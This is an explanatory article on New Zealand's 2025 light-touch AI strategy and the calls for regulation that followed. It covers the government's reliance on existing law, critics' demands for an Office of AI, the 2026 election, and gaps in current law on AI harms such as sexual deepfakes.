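# Criticism of New Zealand's light-touch AI strategy and the calls for regulation

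## The 2025 strategy and the government's case for relying on existing law

On 8 July 2025 the New Zealand government released its first national AI strategy, *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Investing with confidence* (2025). The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) wrote it, and Shane Reti, then Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, signed the foreword. The strategy is aimed mainly at business. The government wants firms to use more AI and intends to deal with any harm through existing laws. Academics, lawyers, the Human Rights Commission and opposition parties have since objected that those laws are not enough, and many of them want new legislation.

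A light-touch approach, as the government uses the phrase, means relying on existing law and voluntary guidance, and amending laws only when needed. Technology-neutral law regulates conduct or outcomes whatever tool a person uses, so a shop that misleads its customers can break consumer law whether a salesperson or a chatbot misled them. Risk-based regulation puts heavier duties on uses of AI with more potential for harm, so software for screening job applicants would carry obligations that a spelling checker would not. Te Tiriti o Waitangi, or the Treaty of Waitangi, is the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown and a basis of the state's obligations to Māori.

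New Zealand was the last OECD member to publish an AI strategy, and embarrassment about this was part of the motive for publishing one. In *Going for Growth*, a June 2025 Cabinet paper that MBIE later released, Reti told colleagues that New Zealand ranked 40th of 188 countries on one index of AI readiness and 35th of 36 on another, and that many such indices give credit for having a strategy. Reti wrote that a public position mattered "for the purposes of overseas rankings and the need to attract foreign capital".

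### From "risk-based" to "principles-based"

Work on an AI policy began under the Labour government. In July 2023 Cabinet directed MBIE and other agencies to report by early 2024 on a joint programme of AI work, according to a minute in MBIE's *Additional Item* (2023). The National-led coalition that took office late in 2023 inherited the task. In June 2024 Judith Collins, who then held the science and digital government portfolios, took a paper to the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee.

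In that paper, which MBIE released as *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Collins proposed a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach to AI regulation". She said ministers should regulate only to unlock innovation or address acute risks, and should then prefer adapting existing mechanisms to writing a standalone AI Act. She argued that privacy, consumer protection and human rights law was already largely technology-neutral, and that because AI has so many possible uses, rules written around "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" might be too broad in many contexts and harm productivity. If ministers needed to do more, they could use voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards or audit requirements.

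The committee's minute of 26 June 2024, which MBIE (2024) released alongside the paper, uses the phrase "proportionate and risk-based" but not "light-touch". On 30 June 2025 Cabinet agreed to signal a "light touch, principles-based approach", in a minute that MBIE (2025) released with Reti's paper, and the published strategy uses nearly the same words. The new wording dropped "risk-based" and "proportionate". The 2025 minute's summary of the earlier decision covers AI uptake and the OECD's principles but omits the part about risk.

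This probably changed less than the wording suggests. Collins's paper did not classify AI uses or list dangerous ones, so Reti had no scheme to abolish. In 2024, "risk-based" described how ministers would decide whether to act at all. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) read the strategy as consistent with Collins's stated wish to avoid AI-specific legislation. But the strategy does not sort AI uses by danger. MBIE praises local successes including an app that estimates how much grass is in a paddock and a system that looks for signs of heart and kidney disease in eye scans. The strategy applies the same policy to both, and any difference in the legal duties that apply to them has to come from other law.

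Cabinet had agreed that the strategy would commit New Zealand to rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD", but the published text does not include that commitment. The Cabinet minute does not name the comparators. Since the OECD includes European Union members, which have an AI Act, as well as countries without one, the commitment could have limited regulation significantly or hardly at all, depending on the countries chosen.

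Collins had told ministers that the Crown might have Treaty obligations from the development and use of AI. After meeting a group of iwi (tribal) leaders who work on data, she also reported a common view that the danger for Māori lay in missing out on better services. Neither Reti's paper nor the strategy mentions the Treaty. The strategy does include a case study on Māori cultural knowledge, in which MBIE acknowledges the risk that developers will train models on that knowledge without consent. MBIE adds that Te Puni Kōkiri, the government's Māori development ministry, is exploring ways to prevent commercial misappropriation.

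### The argument, step by step

MBIE argues that big countries have the advantage in building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because these models often cost hundreds of millions of dollars and depend on datasets that large technology companies control. It says New Zealand would do better as a sophisticated adopter that finds, adapts and deploys other people's models quickly, and that builds niche products where it has an edge. MBIE points to Halter, which combines AI with wearable devices for managing cattle, and to Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster and technology organisation whose software transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language, with 92% accuracy.

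A country that imports its AI can still set strict rules on how firms use it, so the case for a light touch also depends on the claim that uncertainty about rules deters investment. MBIE writes that some businesses are holding back until they know how existing law applies to AI and what compliance duties might come next. A commitment to stable policy is meant to reduce the worry about future duties, and guidance is meant to clarify current ones.

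The New Zealand evidence for this claim is mixed. Collins's paper cited a 2021 survey in which only 28% of businesses said they understood the legal and ethical implications of AI well. It also cited a survey in which 78% of small-business respondents worried that AI was outpacing regulation, which could support more law as easily as less. Newshub's *Eighty-two percent of NZ businesses feel Government should legislate over AI* (2023) reported that most senior leaders in another survey wanted legislation. The government prefers to offer businesses certainty by signalling that no new statute is coming, though a statute might provide certainty too.

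MBIE responds to concerns about harm by arguing that existing law already covers AI. Privacy, consumer protection and human rights statutes are largely technology-neutral, and the government can update them "as and when needed". Critics most strongly dispute whether these laws work in practice. MBIE cites new risks as a reason to amend the law, but it also undertakes to remove "unintended and unwanted barriers" to AI. It sets no timetable for either and names no statute for review.

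The remaining step concerns the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding international standard that the strategy adopts as its ethical framework. They consist of five values and five recommendations to governments. The values are:

- growth that many people share in, that lasts and that improves their lives
- respect for human rights and democracy, which takes in privacy and fair treatment
- openness about AI systems, and explainability, meaning that people can understand how a system reached its result
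- systems that are safe, secure and hard to break
- accountability on the part of those who build and run the systems

Collins's paper described the Principles as "soft law", meaning that nobody enforces them, though the OECD reviews progress and countries that sign up are strongly expected to carry them out. MBIE concludes that adopting them "does not require additional regulatory overlay beyond existing law". That seems right as an account of what New Zealand owes the OECD, but it does not show that existing law delivers values such as explainability, and MBIE does not test the five values against the statutes. Reti's Cabinet paper relied on the other half of the OECD text, the recommendations to governments. The "five main principles" it names are an enabling policy environment, local skills, an AI ecosystem, international cooperation and research, while the values appear in the paper's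 appendix.

### Where the numbers come from

Reti's headline figure, NZ$76 billion added to the economy by 2038, comes from Microsoft and Accenture's *New Zealand's Generative AI opportunity* (2024). Microsoft sells generative AI, and Accenture, a consultancy, did the modelling. Accenture's analysts examined more than 19,000 work tasks across 400 occupations and judged that AI could assist with 24% of them and automate another 14%, which would free 275 hours per worker each year. They converted the saved time into a productivity gain and applied it to a GDP forecast, assuming gradual adoption. The NZ$76 billion is the extra output in 2038 alone, equal to about 15% of the NZ$495 billion baseline, and is the middle of three scenarios.

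| Scenario | Years to full adoption | Main assumptions | Extra annual GDP by 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5 | Automation only; workers cannot adapt their skills; unemployment can rise | NZ$39 billion |
| Central | 15 | Automation and assistance; every worker finds a job, perhaps a worse one | NZ$76 billion |
| Upside | 10 | Automation and assistance; every worker finds a job, with better jobs favoured | NZ$102 billion |

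The fastest adoption produces the smallest gain, because in that scenario firms use AI only to replace labour. This fits awkwardly with the government's message to get moving. The scenarios also do not compare strict regulation with light regulation, so the figure supports adopting AI but provides little evidence on how to govern it. Accenture did list a clear policy framework and public trust among six conditions for success. Microsoft warned in its announcement of the study, *Generative AI expected to more than double New Zealand's productivity* (2024), that the gain could shrink to NZ$39 billion without a more strategic approach. By the time the estimate reached Cabinet, it had become "up to $75 billion", which presents a central case as something like a maximum.

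The strategy's two figures on uptake describe different kinds of firm. Its figure of 67% for larger businesses using AI comes from a July 2024 survey of 200 senior leaders in organisations with at least 100 staff. Datacom, the technology company that commissioned the survey, reported the result as two thirds, up from 48% a year before, in *Big jump in AI usage in Kiwi companies*. The survey also found that only 13% of the firms using AI had audit and governance frameworks for it, a finding MBIE left out.

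The finding that 68% of small and medium firms had no plans for AI comes from a business survey by the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research. Spark, a telecommunications company, publicised it in September 2024 when announcing an AI training course for its business customers. According to Scoop's *68% Of New Zealand's Small And Medium Businesses Have No Plans*, the main barriers firms gave were a lack of understanding and a belief that AI had little value for them. MBIE compared the 68% with an Australian figure of 38%.

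Both numbers are now out of date. Datacom's *2026 State of AI Index* (2026) reports that 91% of New Zealand organisations use AI. *New Zealand SMEs widen AI adoption gap, MYOB finds* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 36% of small and medium firms were proactively using AI, up from 32% a year earlier.

### Voluntary guidance for businesses

MBIE had commissioned its own survey of 500 small and medium firms and published the findings in the same month as the strategy. In *AI adoption by New Zealand small and medium-sized businesses* (2025), the ministry reported that 94% of the firms knew of at least one AI tool. Many did not know where to start or worried about accuracy, privacy and security, and they wanted practical help.

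The government released its Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses together with the strategy. MBIE's *Artificial Intelligence strategy and business guidance now available* (2025) describes it as "a practical, voluntary guide". It covers sole traders and non-profits as well as companies. Under the guidance, a firm first works out why it wants AI, then checks its general foundations, such as governance, privacy and security, and then considers the particular system through its life cycle. MBIE's *About this guidance* lets firms decide how relevant each part is to them. The ministry still calls New Zealand's approach "proportionate" and "risk based", although the strategy dropped that wording. In the guidance, this means that each business classifies its own risks and treats them according to their likelihood, magnitude and context.

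The guidance is voluntary, but its chapter *Governance and accountability* lists binding laws that may apply to AI, including the Privacy Act 2020, the Human Rights Act 1993 and the Fair Trading Act 1986, which bans misleading conduct. A hypothetical case shows how technology-neutral law is supposed to work. Three companies that dominate the smart thermostat market each buy the same AI pricing tool, which pools their private pricing data and recommends prices to all three. Their prices rise in unison, although the companies never speak to one another. Even without an AI-specific law, they risk breaching the cartel ban in the Commerce Act 1986, a criminal offence that can carry a prison sentence. The example favours the case for existing law, though, because market analysts could see the prices and a regulator, the Commerce Commission, had the power to investigate.

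### What ministers knew

Reti's short Cabinet paper restates the preference against standalone AI laws without comparing it with an AI Act, binding duties for high-risk uses or a new regulator. Because Reti proposed no regulatory change, officials did not prepare a regulatory impact statement, the analysis that normally accompanies a proposal to regulate. The decision to rely on existing law therefore did not receive the scrutiny that a proposed law change would have. The paper also sought no new money for the strategy.

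Reti told ministers that New Zealand had the second-highest level of concern about AI among 32 countries in a 2024 Ipsos poll. Ministers also learned that the universities, research institutes and industry bodies MBIE had consulted broadly agreed that a strategy was needed, but that many wanted more direct government intervention, through more intensive policy work and investment in national capabilities. Reti reported that MBIE would monitor workforce trends with the employers' lobby BusinessNZ and the Council of Trade Unions.

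The Privacy Commissioner, who asked for a comment to go into the paper, gave the strongest warning. The Commissioner supported the ambition and agreed that New Zealand did not need AI-specific regulation "at this stage", but said there were "known regulatory gaps" and that updating the Privacy Act would be an achievable first step. The Commissioner had not yet seen any work on where existing regulation worked well and where it fell short.

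In 2024 the Commissioner had already asked for quick progress on how existing law applies to AI, so that ministers could judge whether it needed strengthening. The committee noted the concern and recorded that agencies "may consider" the question. When Cabinet endorsed reliance on existing law in 2025, it had been told that the Commissioner, who opposed an AI Act for the time being, had not seen the supporting analysis. The preference for existing law may still be correct, but ministers had little information to check it against.

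### Who welcomed the strategy

Business groups welcomed the strategy, mostly because the government had taken a position at all. Simon Bridges, chief executive of the Auckland Business Chamber, said in the Chamber's *New AI strategy a confidence boost for Kiwi business* (2025) that the strategy "cuts through the fog" for small firms unsure where to begin. BusinessNZ strongly supported the guidance and asked for fewer regulatory barriers. Its director of advocacy, Catherine Beard, argued in Scoop's *National AI Strategy Will Boost Business Large And Small* that New Zealand need not be "entirely bespoke" and could reasonably align its policy with other OECD countries.

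The technology sector welcomed the strategy with more reservations. AI Forum NZ, an industry and research association that had wanted a strategy since 2017, called it a "first step" and said that without it government and industry risked acting inconsistently. Graeme Muller, chief executive of the industry body NZTech, acknowledged doubts about fairness and about MBIE's use of AI in drafting the text, but concluded in *Aotearoa's first AI strategy* that a first strategy was better than none. Mace (2025), in *Govt's AI 'strategy' is nothing of the sort, says tech sector*, reported harsher criticism from leading figures in the sector, who complained that the strategy lacked specifics and measurable goals.

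Two experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released* also saw merit in the strategy. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in AI governance who chairs the AI Forum's Māori advisory group, thought the strategy documents' many references to Māori data and culture amounted to fair consideration of Treaty principles, even without a heading for the Treaty. Adrian Clark, an associate professor at the University of Canterbury, called the focus on adoption "sensible" and agreed that New Zealand should not try to compete in building generative models, though Clark thought its researchers could still compete in other kinds of AI. Clark also thought the part of the strategy on barriers to adoption needed more detail on the government's response to worries about ethics and the replacement of workers.

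## What the critics charge and what they want instead

Academics began to object on the day the strategy came out. Andrew Lensen, who directs the AI programme at Victoria University of Wellington, told the Science Media Centre that principles were "not nearly sufficient" to reduce the harm, bias and inequity that AI can cause. He wanted clear legislation and "well-resourced enforcement mechanisms", neither of which MBIE included in the strategy.

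Lensen's *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* assessed each of the government's undertakings. Lensen thought there were few barriers to reduce, and that the regulatory guidance only said the government would not regulate. Capacity was supposed to grow in universities that were cutting courses and staff. Responsible adoption depended on the 42-page guide for businesses, which Lensen found useful on bias, accuracy and human oversight, but firms do not have to follow it. The complaint about capacity is the easiest to challenge, because MBIE cites several large sums from the 2025 Budget, including NZ$213 million for tuition and training subsidies. But that money supports tertiary education in general, and MBIE does not say how much of it will reach AI courses.

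Collin Bjork, a communication lecturer at Massey University, called the announcement a "nothing burger". Bjork said that the government had mostly pointed to existing investments and policies, had set out no practical steps on safety and ethics, and was relying on legislation, "a chunk" of which was out of date. The business guide contains many practical steps, so the second criticism holds only if Bjork meant mandatory ones. On outdated law, Bjork mentioned media regulation, where other countries have passed laws to control large technology companies, but did not name a New Zealand statute that falls short.

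Adrian Clark made a narrower request, for more detail on the replacement of workers. MBIE had written more about jobs in a May 2025 draft, which Lensen obtained with an official information request, but later cut it. In the draft, MBIE wrote that AI would create some jobs, change others and displace some tasks, and that predictions of mass layoffs in the near term were "likely overblown". The published strategy mentions displacement mainly to say that the media dwell on it too much and that this hurts business confidence.

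The draft differed from the final version in other ways. It still described the government's approach as "proportionate and risk-based", with guardrails "where needed", and it promised to refresh the list of actions in 2026. It also had four indicators of success: AI research activity, business use of AI, enrolment in relevant courses and New Zealand's place in an international ranking. Mace reported that technology leaders later complained that the final version had no measurable goals. Restoring the four indicators would have done more to address that complaint than Lensen's, because none of them measured harm.

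### Te Tiriti and Māori data

Lensen also objected in July 2025 that the strategy never mentions the Treaty of Waitangi. The practical worry was about imported systems. For example, a health provider might buy diagnostic software built in the United States, and the strategy contains no guidance on checking and adjusting it for New Zealand's population. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in AI governance, found the strategy documents fair to Māori, citing "tens of references" to Māori, Māori data and tikanga (customary practice).

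Lensen is right about the text of MBIE's strategy. Taiuru's count was for the documents together, and it does not fit the strategy alone, where "Māori" occurs seven times, mostly in the case study on cultural intellectual property, and "tikanga" does not occur. The companion material has more about Māori. MBIE lists respect for the Māori language, tikanga and Māori data among the values behind its business guide. In its chapter on governance, it suggests Māori representation in decision-making where a project's scale and resources allow, and in its transparency checklist it invites firms to disclose whether they have consulted Māori.

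*Māori Data and AI*, separate and more direct government advice on data.govt.nz, defines Māori data sovereignty as the right of Māori to collect and own their data and to choose who uses it. It advises businesses to avoid training AI on Māori data without explicit permission, but following the advice is voluntary.

In slides from the same month, Taiuru (2025) also noted that the strategy mentions neither Te Tiriti nor Māori data sovereignty principles. The two experts therefore disagree less about the wording than their comments suggest, but they differ on how much the omission matters. Taiuru argued that strategies often leave such protections out and that the protections exist anyway. For example, the Data and Statistics Act 2022 has a Treaty clause, and two government departments have agreements with iwi leaders about consultation on data.

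This has legal support in a High Court decision, *Te Pou Matakana Limited v Attorney-General*, cited by Dayle Takitimu, who holds the indigenous rights governance role at the Human Rights Commission. Takitimu reads the decision as requiring officials who use a statutory power that engages Māori interests to respect Te Tiriti, even if the statute doesn't mention it. But these duties fall on the Crown, while the strategy is about private firms. A public hospital buying diagnostic software may well have Treaty obligations to consider, but a bank or an employer buying a screening tool would have to look to other law, and the guidance on Māori data contains only a request to take care.

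Government bodies have not always drawn on Māori expertise. When someone asked who had advised on the Treaty aspects of its AI guidance for regulators, the Ministry for Regulation (2026) replied that "no specific Māori expertise" had gone into writing or reviewing it. The ministry said that the guidance was high-level and that it referred readers to other trusted sources. Māori organisations have meanwhile produced their own rules. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reported that Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, had published a framework for AI and was urging government agencies to build it into their policies, which they can decline to do.

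### The open letter

On 1 September 2025 Lensen published an open letter with Chris McGavin, a director of the consultancy LensenMcGavin AI, and Cassandra Mudgway, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Canterbury. They addressed it to the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, and the leader of the opposition, Chris Hipkins, according to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*, and more than 20 experts signed it. The three wanted the main parties to work together on risk-based AI regulation, and they wanted a national body to oversee AI.

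The letter then became a petition. The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* (2025) reported that more than 500 people had signed by November, including Green Party co-leaders Chlöe Swarbrick and Marama Davidson. By February 2026 the count had passed 800, and The Spinoff's *You can trace NZ's lack of AI regulation* (2026) described the letter as addressed to the heads of all the major parties. The sign-up form, *Endorsement of NZ's AI Experts Call for Bipartisan AI Regulation*, collects little more than a name and whether the person is signing for an organisation. The later totals therefore show some public support, but not how many experts agree.

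Lensen and McGavin run LensenMcGavin AI together. Lensen declared the consultancy as an interest when commenting on the letter. McGavin declared no interests, though the same page lists McGavin as the consultancy's director. The connection is relevant because a firm that advises on AI could gain work from new compliance duties. That connection does not explain the support of the other signatories, most of whom are academics with no declared commercial interest.

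The Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation* includes explanations from the authors and comments from several signatories. McGavin agrees with the government that uncertainty holds businesses back, but concludes that the absence of clear rules has "likely stifled innovation more than promoted it". Olivia Erdelyi of the University of Canterbury similarly argues that legal uncertainty keeps adoption below its best level, but adds that too much regulation or the wrong kind would also do damage. Mudgway is concerned about abuse, particularly sexual deepfakes, synthetic images of real people that existing offences may not cover.

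The signatories differ considerably on the form regulation should take. McGavin wants risk-based regulation and would accept either a standalone AI Act or a revision of existing law. Lensen thinks the European Union's AI Act is a good starting point but that New Zealand doesn't need anything as complex. Michael Daubs, a media scholar at the University of Otago and a former government policy analyst, wants binding, risk-based rules in legislation, with redress for people harmed by AI. Daubs also says officials should first identify where current law is weak.

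Alistair Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, thinks New Zealand should concentrate on how people use AI within the country. Knott does not want a New Zealand AI Act that tries to govern how multinational companies develop their systems, which Knott thinks groups of countries can do better. The oversight body would coordinate the work on domestic use and represent the country in international talks between AI safety institutes, since New Zealand has no institute of its own. As an example of domestic use, Knott cites a bill to make search engines bargain with news publishers over the use of their content. Google now puts AI summaries above its search results, and these draw on news stories and keep readers from visiting the sites that published them. Knott thought neither side of Parliament had properly noticed that this made the bill partly about AI.

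Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, also signed but is warier. Yuvaraj divides regulation into permissive, restrictive and wait-and-see approaches, and warns that companies may leave restrictive countries for permissive ones, much as they move to places with low taxes. Yuvaraj thinks different uses of AI will probably need different rules, but considers informed policymaking more urgent, because badly informed rules will either hold back innovation or fail to protect anyone.

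These positions are compatible with the letter, which leaves the choice of legal instrument open, but the experts do not agree on a single proposal that a government could adopt. Support for a national body is firmer than support for any particular statute. Knott's objection would rule out only an Act aimed at developers abroad, not rules on employers, landlords or hospitals that use AI in New Zealand.

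### The Human Rights Commission and an Office of AI

In August 2026 the Human Rights Commission, the country's national human rights institution, made its own proposals in *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026). The commission treats AI as infrastructure that, like roads and power lines, needs long-term planning and public accountability. It starts close to the government's position, saying that New Zealand "does not need to develop an entirely new framework" because international human rights law, domestic legislation and Te Tiriti already supply a foundation. Unlike the government, it also lists what is missing.

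Its first central recommendation is a national strategy for digital infrastructure, grounded in human rights and Te Tiriti, that upholds Māori data sovereignty and has a single point of accountability. The second is a national approach to assessing and reducing the risks of AI, which would cover private companies as well as public agencies. The commission asks for money to play a leading role in the risk work, so it has a stake in that proposal.

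To support the two recommendations, the commission also wants a public register of the algorithms that government agencies use, a system for reporting AI harms, and an AI Safety Institute to carry out technical evaluations of AI systems. It calls for urgent legislation on sexual deepfakes and for clarity on how legal duties apply when a public agency automates its work. Stephen Rainbow, the Chief Human Rights Commissioner, describes human rights as guardrails that help innovation serve people.

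Calls for an Office of AI, a central government unit to coordinate policy, grew louder after Australia announced one in July 2026. In The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026), Lensen called a New Zealand equivalent an "obvious" and inexpensive step that would give the country a place to work out what else it needed. Gehan Gunasekara, a privacy law specialist and associate professor at the University of Auckland, cited the office of the Privacy Commissioner as a precedent, because Parliament created it in 1991, before the privacy rules came into force in 1993. Gunasekara wanted Parliament to set up a high-level group to consider AI regulation and seek the public's views, instead of passing "ad hoc legislation about whatever might win votes".

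The precedent shows that setting up an office before the rules can be useful, but it is less helpful on what kind of office that would be. The Privacy Commissioner is a watchdog that applies a statute, whereas a coordinating unit inside a government department answers to ministers and cannot penalise a company. Such a unit would provide the coordination Knott requested but would largely fail to meet Lensen's original demand for law and funded enforcement.

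The academics renewed the call in September 2026, during a debate over whether countries should slow AI development. In *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, Mitchell (2026) reported that Lensen would welcome a global agreement but thought it would be very hard to reach, and wanted New Zealand to work with other middle-sized powers. Mudgway warned against centring the discussion on the most advanced models, because people were already suffering from sexualised deepfakes and those harms "do not depend on AI reaching some future level of capability".

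### What ministers have answered

No minister appears to have published a reply to the open letter. The closest thing to one is a letter that an MBIE manager sent Lensen four days later, which answered Lensen's July request for drafts of the strategy rather than the open letter (MBIE, 2025). The manager added that it "may be interesting for you to note" Cabinet's June 2024 decision to prefer adapting existing legislation over passing an AI Act. As an example, the manager cited the Privacy Commissioner's new code on biometrics (such as facial recognition), which has legal force under the Privacy Act.

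That is a reasonable example of a regulator writing binding rules for a risky use of AI under an existing statute. However, it depended on the statute letting the Commissioner issue codes, and it does not address the proposal for an oversight body.

Ministers have otherwise restated the policy. At the launch, Inside Government reported, Shane Reti said that New Zealanders would need to develop trust in AI and grant it social licence, and that the government would manage risk through existing law. After the open letter, interest.co.nz wrote that the government had chosen a "patchwork of existing rules" over the dedicated regulation the letter asked for. The Spinoff reported that around the start of August, Luxon urged a business audience in Rotorua to use AI tools and disrupt themselves before events disrupted them. Nicola Willis, the finance minister, hoped AI would help make up for the loss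 of another 8,700 public service jobs. Asked about AI policy for the election, a National spokesperson said the party had aimed to cut barriers to adoption, give clear regulatory guidance and promote responsible use, and would say more during the campaign. None of these statements addresses the argument that principles need enforcement.

### The parties and the 2026 election

Labour took up much of the critics' case. Its AI Action Plan, *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, accuses National of a light-touch approach that "relies too much on existing law" and on decisions by overseas technology companies. It promises an Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a senior minister responsible for AI and a published programme of work. The office would set standards for responsible use and expectations for government purchasing. Labour says it would fund the office from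 existing resources, which fits Lensen's description of a cheap first step but leaves unclear how much the office could do.

Enforcement would fall more naturally to a separate online safety regulator. Labour would also ban non-consensual deepfake pornography, create a framework for paying creators whose work AI companies use, and work with iwi and hapū (subtribes) on the governance of Māori data. A person would remain accountable whenever a government decision affected someone's access to a service. Five tests would guide its decisions on AI:

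- whether people other than the technology's owners share the gains
- whether workers have a real say in how their workplaces use AI
- whether a human oversees government decisions that affect people's lives
- whether AI companies use energy, water and land responsibly and pay their share
- whether New Zealanders keep control of their data, creative work and infrastructure

Labour proposes "a proportionate approach to regulation" and a review of how privacy, consumer and employment protections apply to AI, but it does not promise an AI Act. The language is close to what Cabinet agreed in 2024, and the review resembles work the Privacy Commissioner asked for that year. Labour differs from the government mainly in proposing new institutions and committing to look for gaps in the law.

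The Greens had gone first, calling in late July 2026 for a one-year moratorium on new consents for data centres. Swarbrick told The Spinoff that the pause would give the government "breathing room" to write rules and that more AI policy would follow. ACT, one of National's two coalition partners, would not tell The Spinoff whether it would release an AI policy, although its MP Laura McClure had a bill before Parliament to criminalise sexual deepfakes. New Zealand First, the other partner, did not respond. The article did not cover Opportunity, a centrist party that later proved very important.

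The official count on 27 November 2026 left National, ACT and New Zealand First with 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to News Wire's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026). Luxon had repeatedly ruled out working with Opportunity during the campaign, but now needed its support. Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) quoted Luxon, by then caretaker prime minister, saying talks would take "as long as it takes". Labour would also struggle to get into government and carry out its plan. Neville's *Wtf is going on and other burning post-election questions, answered* (2026) reported that Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori would fall short of a majority even with Opportunity's support.

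Luxon met Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November, but by 4 December the negotiations had made little progress. Oliver (2026), in *How are coalition talks going?*, relayed reports that the parties were waiting for recounts in two electorates, that New Zealand First and Opportunity had not talked to each other, and that insiders expected no deal before Christmas. Wong has made a commitment to Te Tiriti a condition of any agreement, which could in principle affect the AI strategy, which omits it. But the disputes Oliver lists concern matters such as the Treaty Principles Bill, pay equity and voting rules, not AI. The Electoral Commission has said it could organise a second election in six weeks if the talks fail.

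## Whether existing New Zealand law covers AI harms

The government's claim that existing law is enough rests mainly on five statutes. Parliament passed all of them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and three date from the 20th century. The table gives their maximum penalties as of July 2025, when MBIE published the strategy. Netsafe, which appears in the table, is a non-profit online safety organisation.

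| Law | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act 2020 | Mishandling personal information | Privacy Commissioner; Human Rights Review Tribunal | Damages of up to NZ$350,000; fines of up to NZ$10,000 for a few offences |
| Human Rights Act 1993 | Discrimination in areas such as work, housing and services | Human Rights Commission, through mediation; Human Rights Review Tribunal | Damages of up to NZ$350,000 |
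| Fair Trading Act 1986 | Misleading conduct and false claims by businesses | Commerce Commission; anyone can also sue | Compensation; for false claims, company fines of up to NZ$600,000 per offence |
| Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 | Posting material to cause serious emotional distress; posting intimate recordings without consent | Police; Netsafe and the District Court deal with complaints and removal | Two years in prison or a NZ$50,000 fine |
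| Crimes Act 1961 | Making or sharing covert intimate recordings | Police | Three years in prison |

The Fair Trading Act is the government's best example of an existing law that covers AI harms. It doesn't require intent, so a shop can be liable for a refund policy that its chatbot made up. In November 2026 the Commerce Commission published guidance on how this Act and the Commerce Act apply to AI. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026), Anne Callinan, the commission's deputy chair, said that using AI "does not shift that accountability and responsibility". The commission wants boards to track where AI influences their firms' decisions. Directors also have a general duty of care under the Companies Act 1993, which the law firm Duncan Cotterill's *New Zealand releases 'Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses'* lists among the laws relevant to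 AI.

The guidance only explains duties that firms already had. The Commerce Commission's earlier *Q and As AI webinar* explained that both Acts deal with conduct after it has happened, while newer AI and digital laws tend to set rules for certain activities in advance. This difference matters more for a false answer in a private chat, which the customer may never realise is false, than for a misleading billboard, which anyone can see and report. The Act is also little use against a scammer who is abroad and hard to identify. New Zealand's Online Scams Code asks technology companies to act against scams, but it is voluntary and, as MacManus (2026) pointed out in *New Zealand is falling behind on tech regulations*, no regulator enforces it.

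Breaches of discrimination law are similarly hard to detect. The Human Rights Act bans indirect discrimination, meaning a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages people because of their race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic, unless there is a good reason for it. An employer whose screening software keeps rejecting Māori applicants could therefore break the law without intending to. But an applicant who gets a standard rejection email may not know that the employer used software, and can't see how it treated everyone else. The Act doesn't require the employer to disclose the software or test it for bias, and a case normally starts with a complaint from someone who suspects discrimination.

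### A sexual deepfake under current law

Suppose a man copies a former classmate's photo from social media, uses a "nudify" app to turn it into a fake nude, and sends it to her friends. New Zealand's first prosecution for sexual deepfakes involved similar facts. According to *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images* (Higgins, 2026), the offender, then 19, altered photos of four young women between June and October 2024. One of the original photos showed a victim with her father at a campfire.

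The obvious charge would be making an intimate visual recording, under the Crimes Act. The main part of the definition covers a recording of someone who is naked, undressing or having sex in a place where they could reasonably expect privacy, such as a bedroom. Cassandra Mudgway, the law lecturer who co-wrote the open letter, told the Science Media Centre that a deepfake has no such place "because it is not real". The campfire photo shows a real place, but the woman was wearing clothes, so no camera recorded her naked. The definition also covers filming up or through someone's clothing, wherever it happens, but that too requires a recording of the person's real body.

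The Harmful Digital Communications Act makes it an offence to post an intimate visual recording without consent, and prosecutors do not have to prove an intention to cause harm. But the Act's definition of a recording depends on a private place or on filming someone's real body, which leaves police with an older, more general offence for AI-generated images. Under that offence, they must show that the person who posted the image intended to cause harm, that it would harm an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position, and that it did harm the victim. The Act defines harm as serious emotional distress.

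That offence does not depend on whether an image is real. In a case summarised by the District Court of New Zealand (2020), a man who had sent real naked pictures of a woman to her family pleaded guilty and received nine months' supervision and 40 hours' community work. Intent is hard to prove because a defendant can say the images were a joke. A court can infer intent from what someone did, but the first deepfake prosecution relied on a confession. The victim's father, who worked in IT, built a fake website and sent the link to an account that was sharing the pictures. Higgins (2025) reports in *NZ makes first deepfake porn prosecution* that the offender entered his phone number to get a password, the victim recognised the number, and he admitted to her that he had shared the images because he felt rejected.

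In May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 24 months' intensive supervision. The case shows that existing law can be used to convict someone over sexual deepfakes, but few victims have a parent who can investigate as this one did. The general offence also covers only posting, so it would not apply to someone who made the images but never posted them.

### What McClure's bill would change

ACT MP Laura McClure's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* would change the definition of an intimate visual recording in both Acts. The definition would include a recording that someone "created, synthesised, or altered" without the subject's knowledge or consent and that appears to show the subject naked, in underwear, having sex, or washing or undressing. The "subject" would include anyone who appears to be in the recording. The new wording does not mention a private place, which addresses Mudgway's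 objection. Prosecutors could use the offences that don't require an intention to cause harm, and making a deepfake could become a crime even if nobody posted it.

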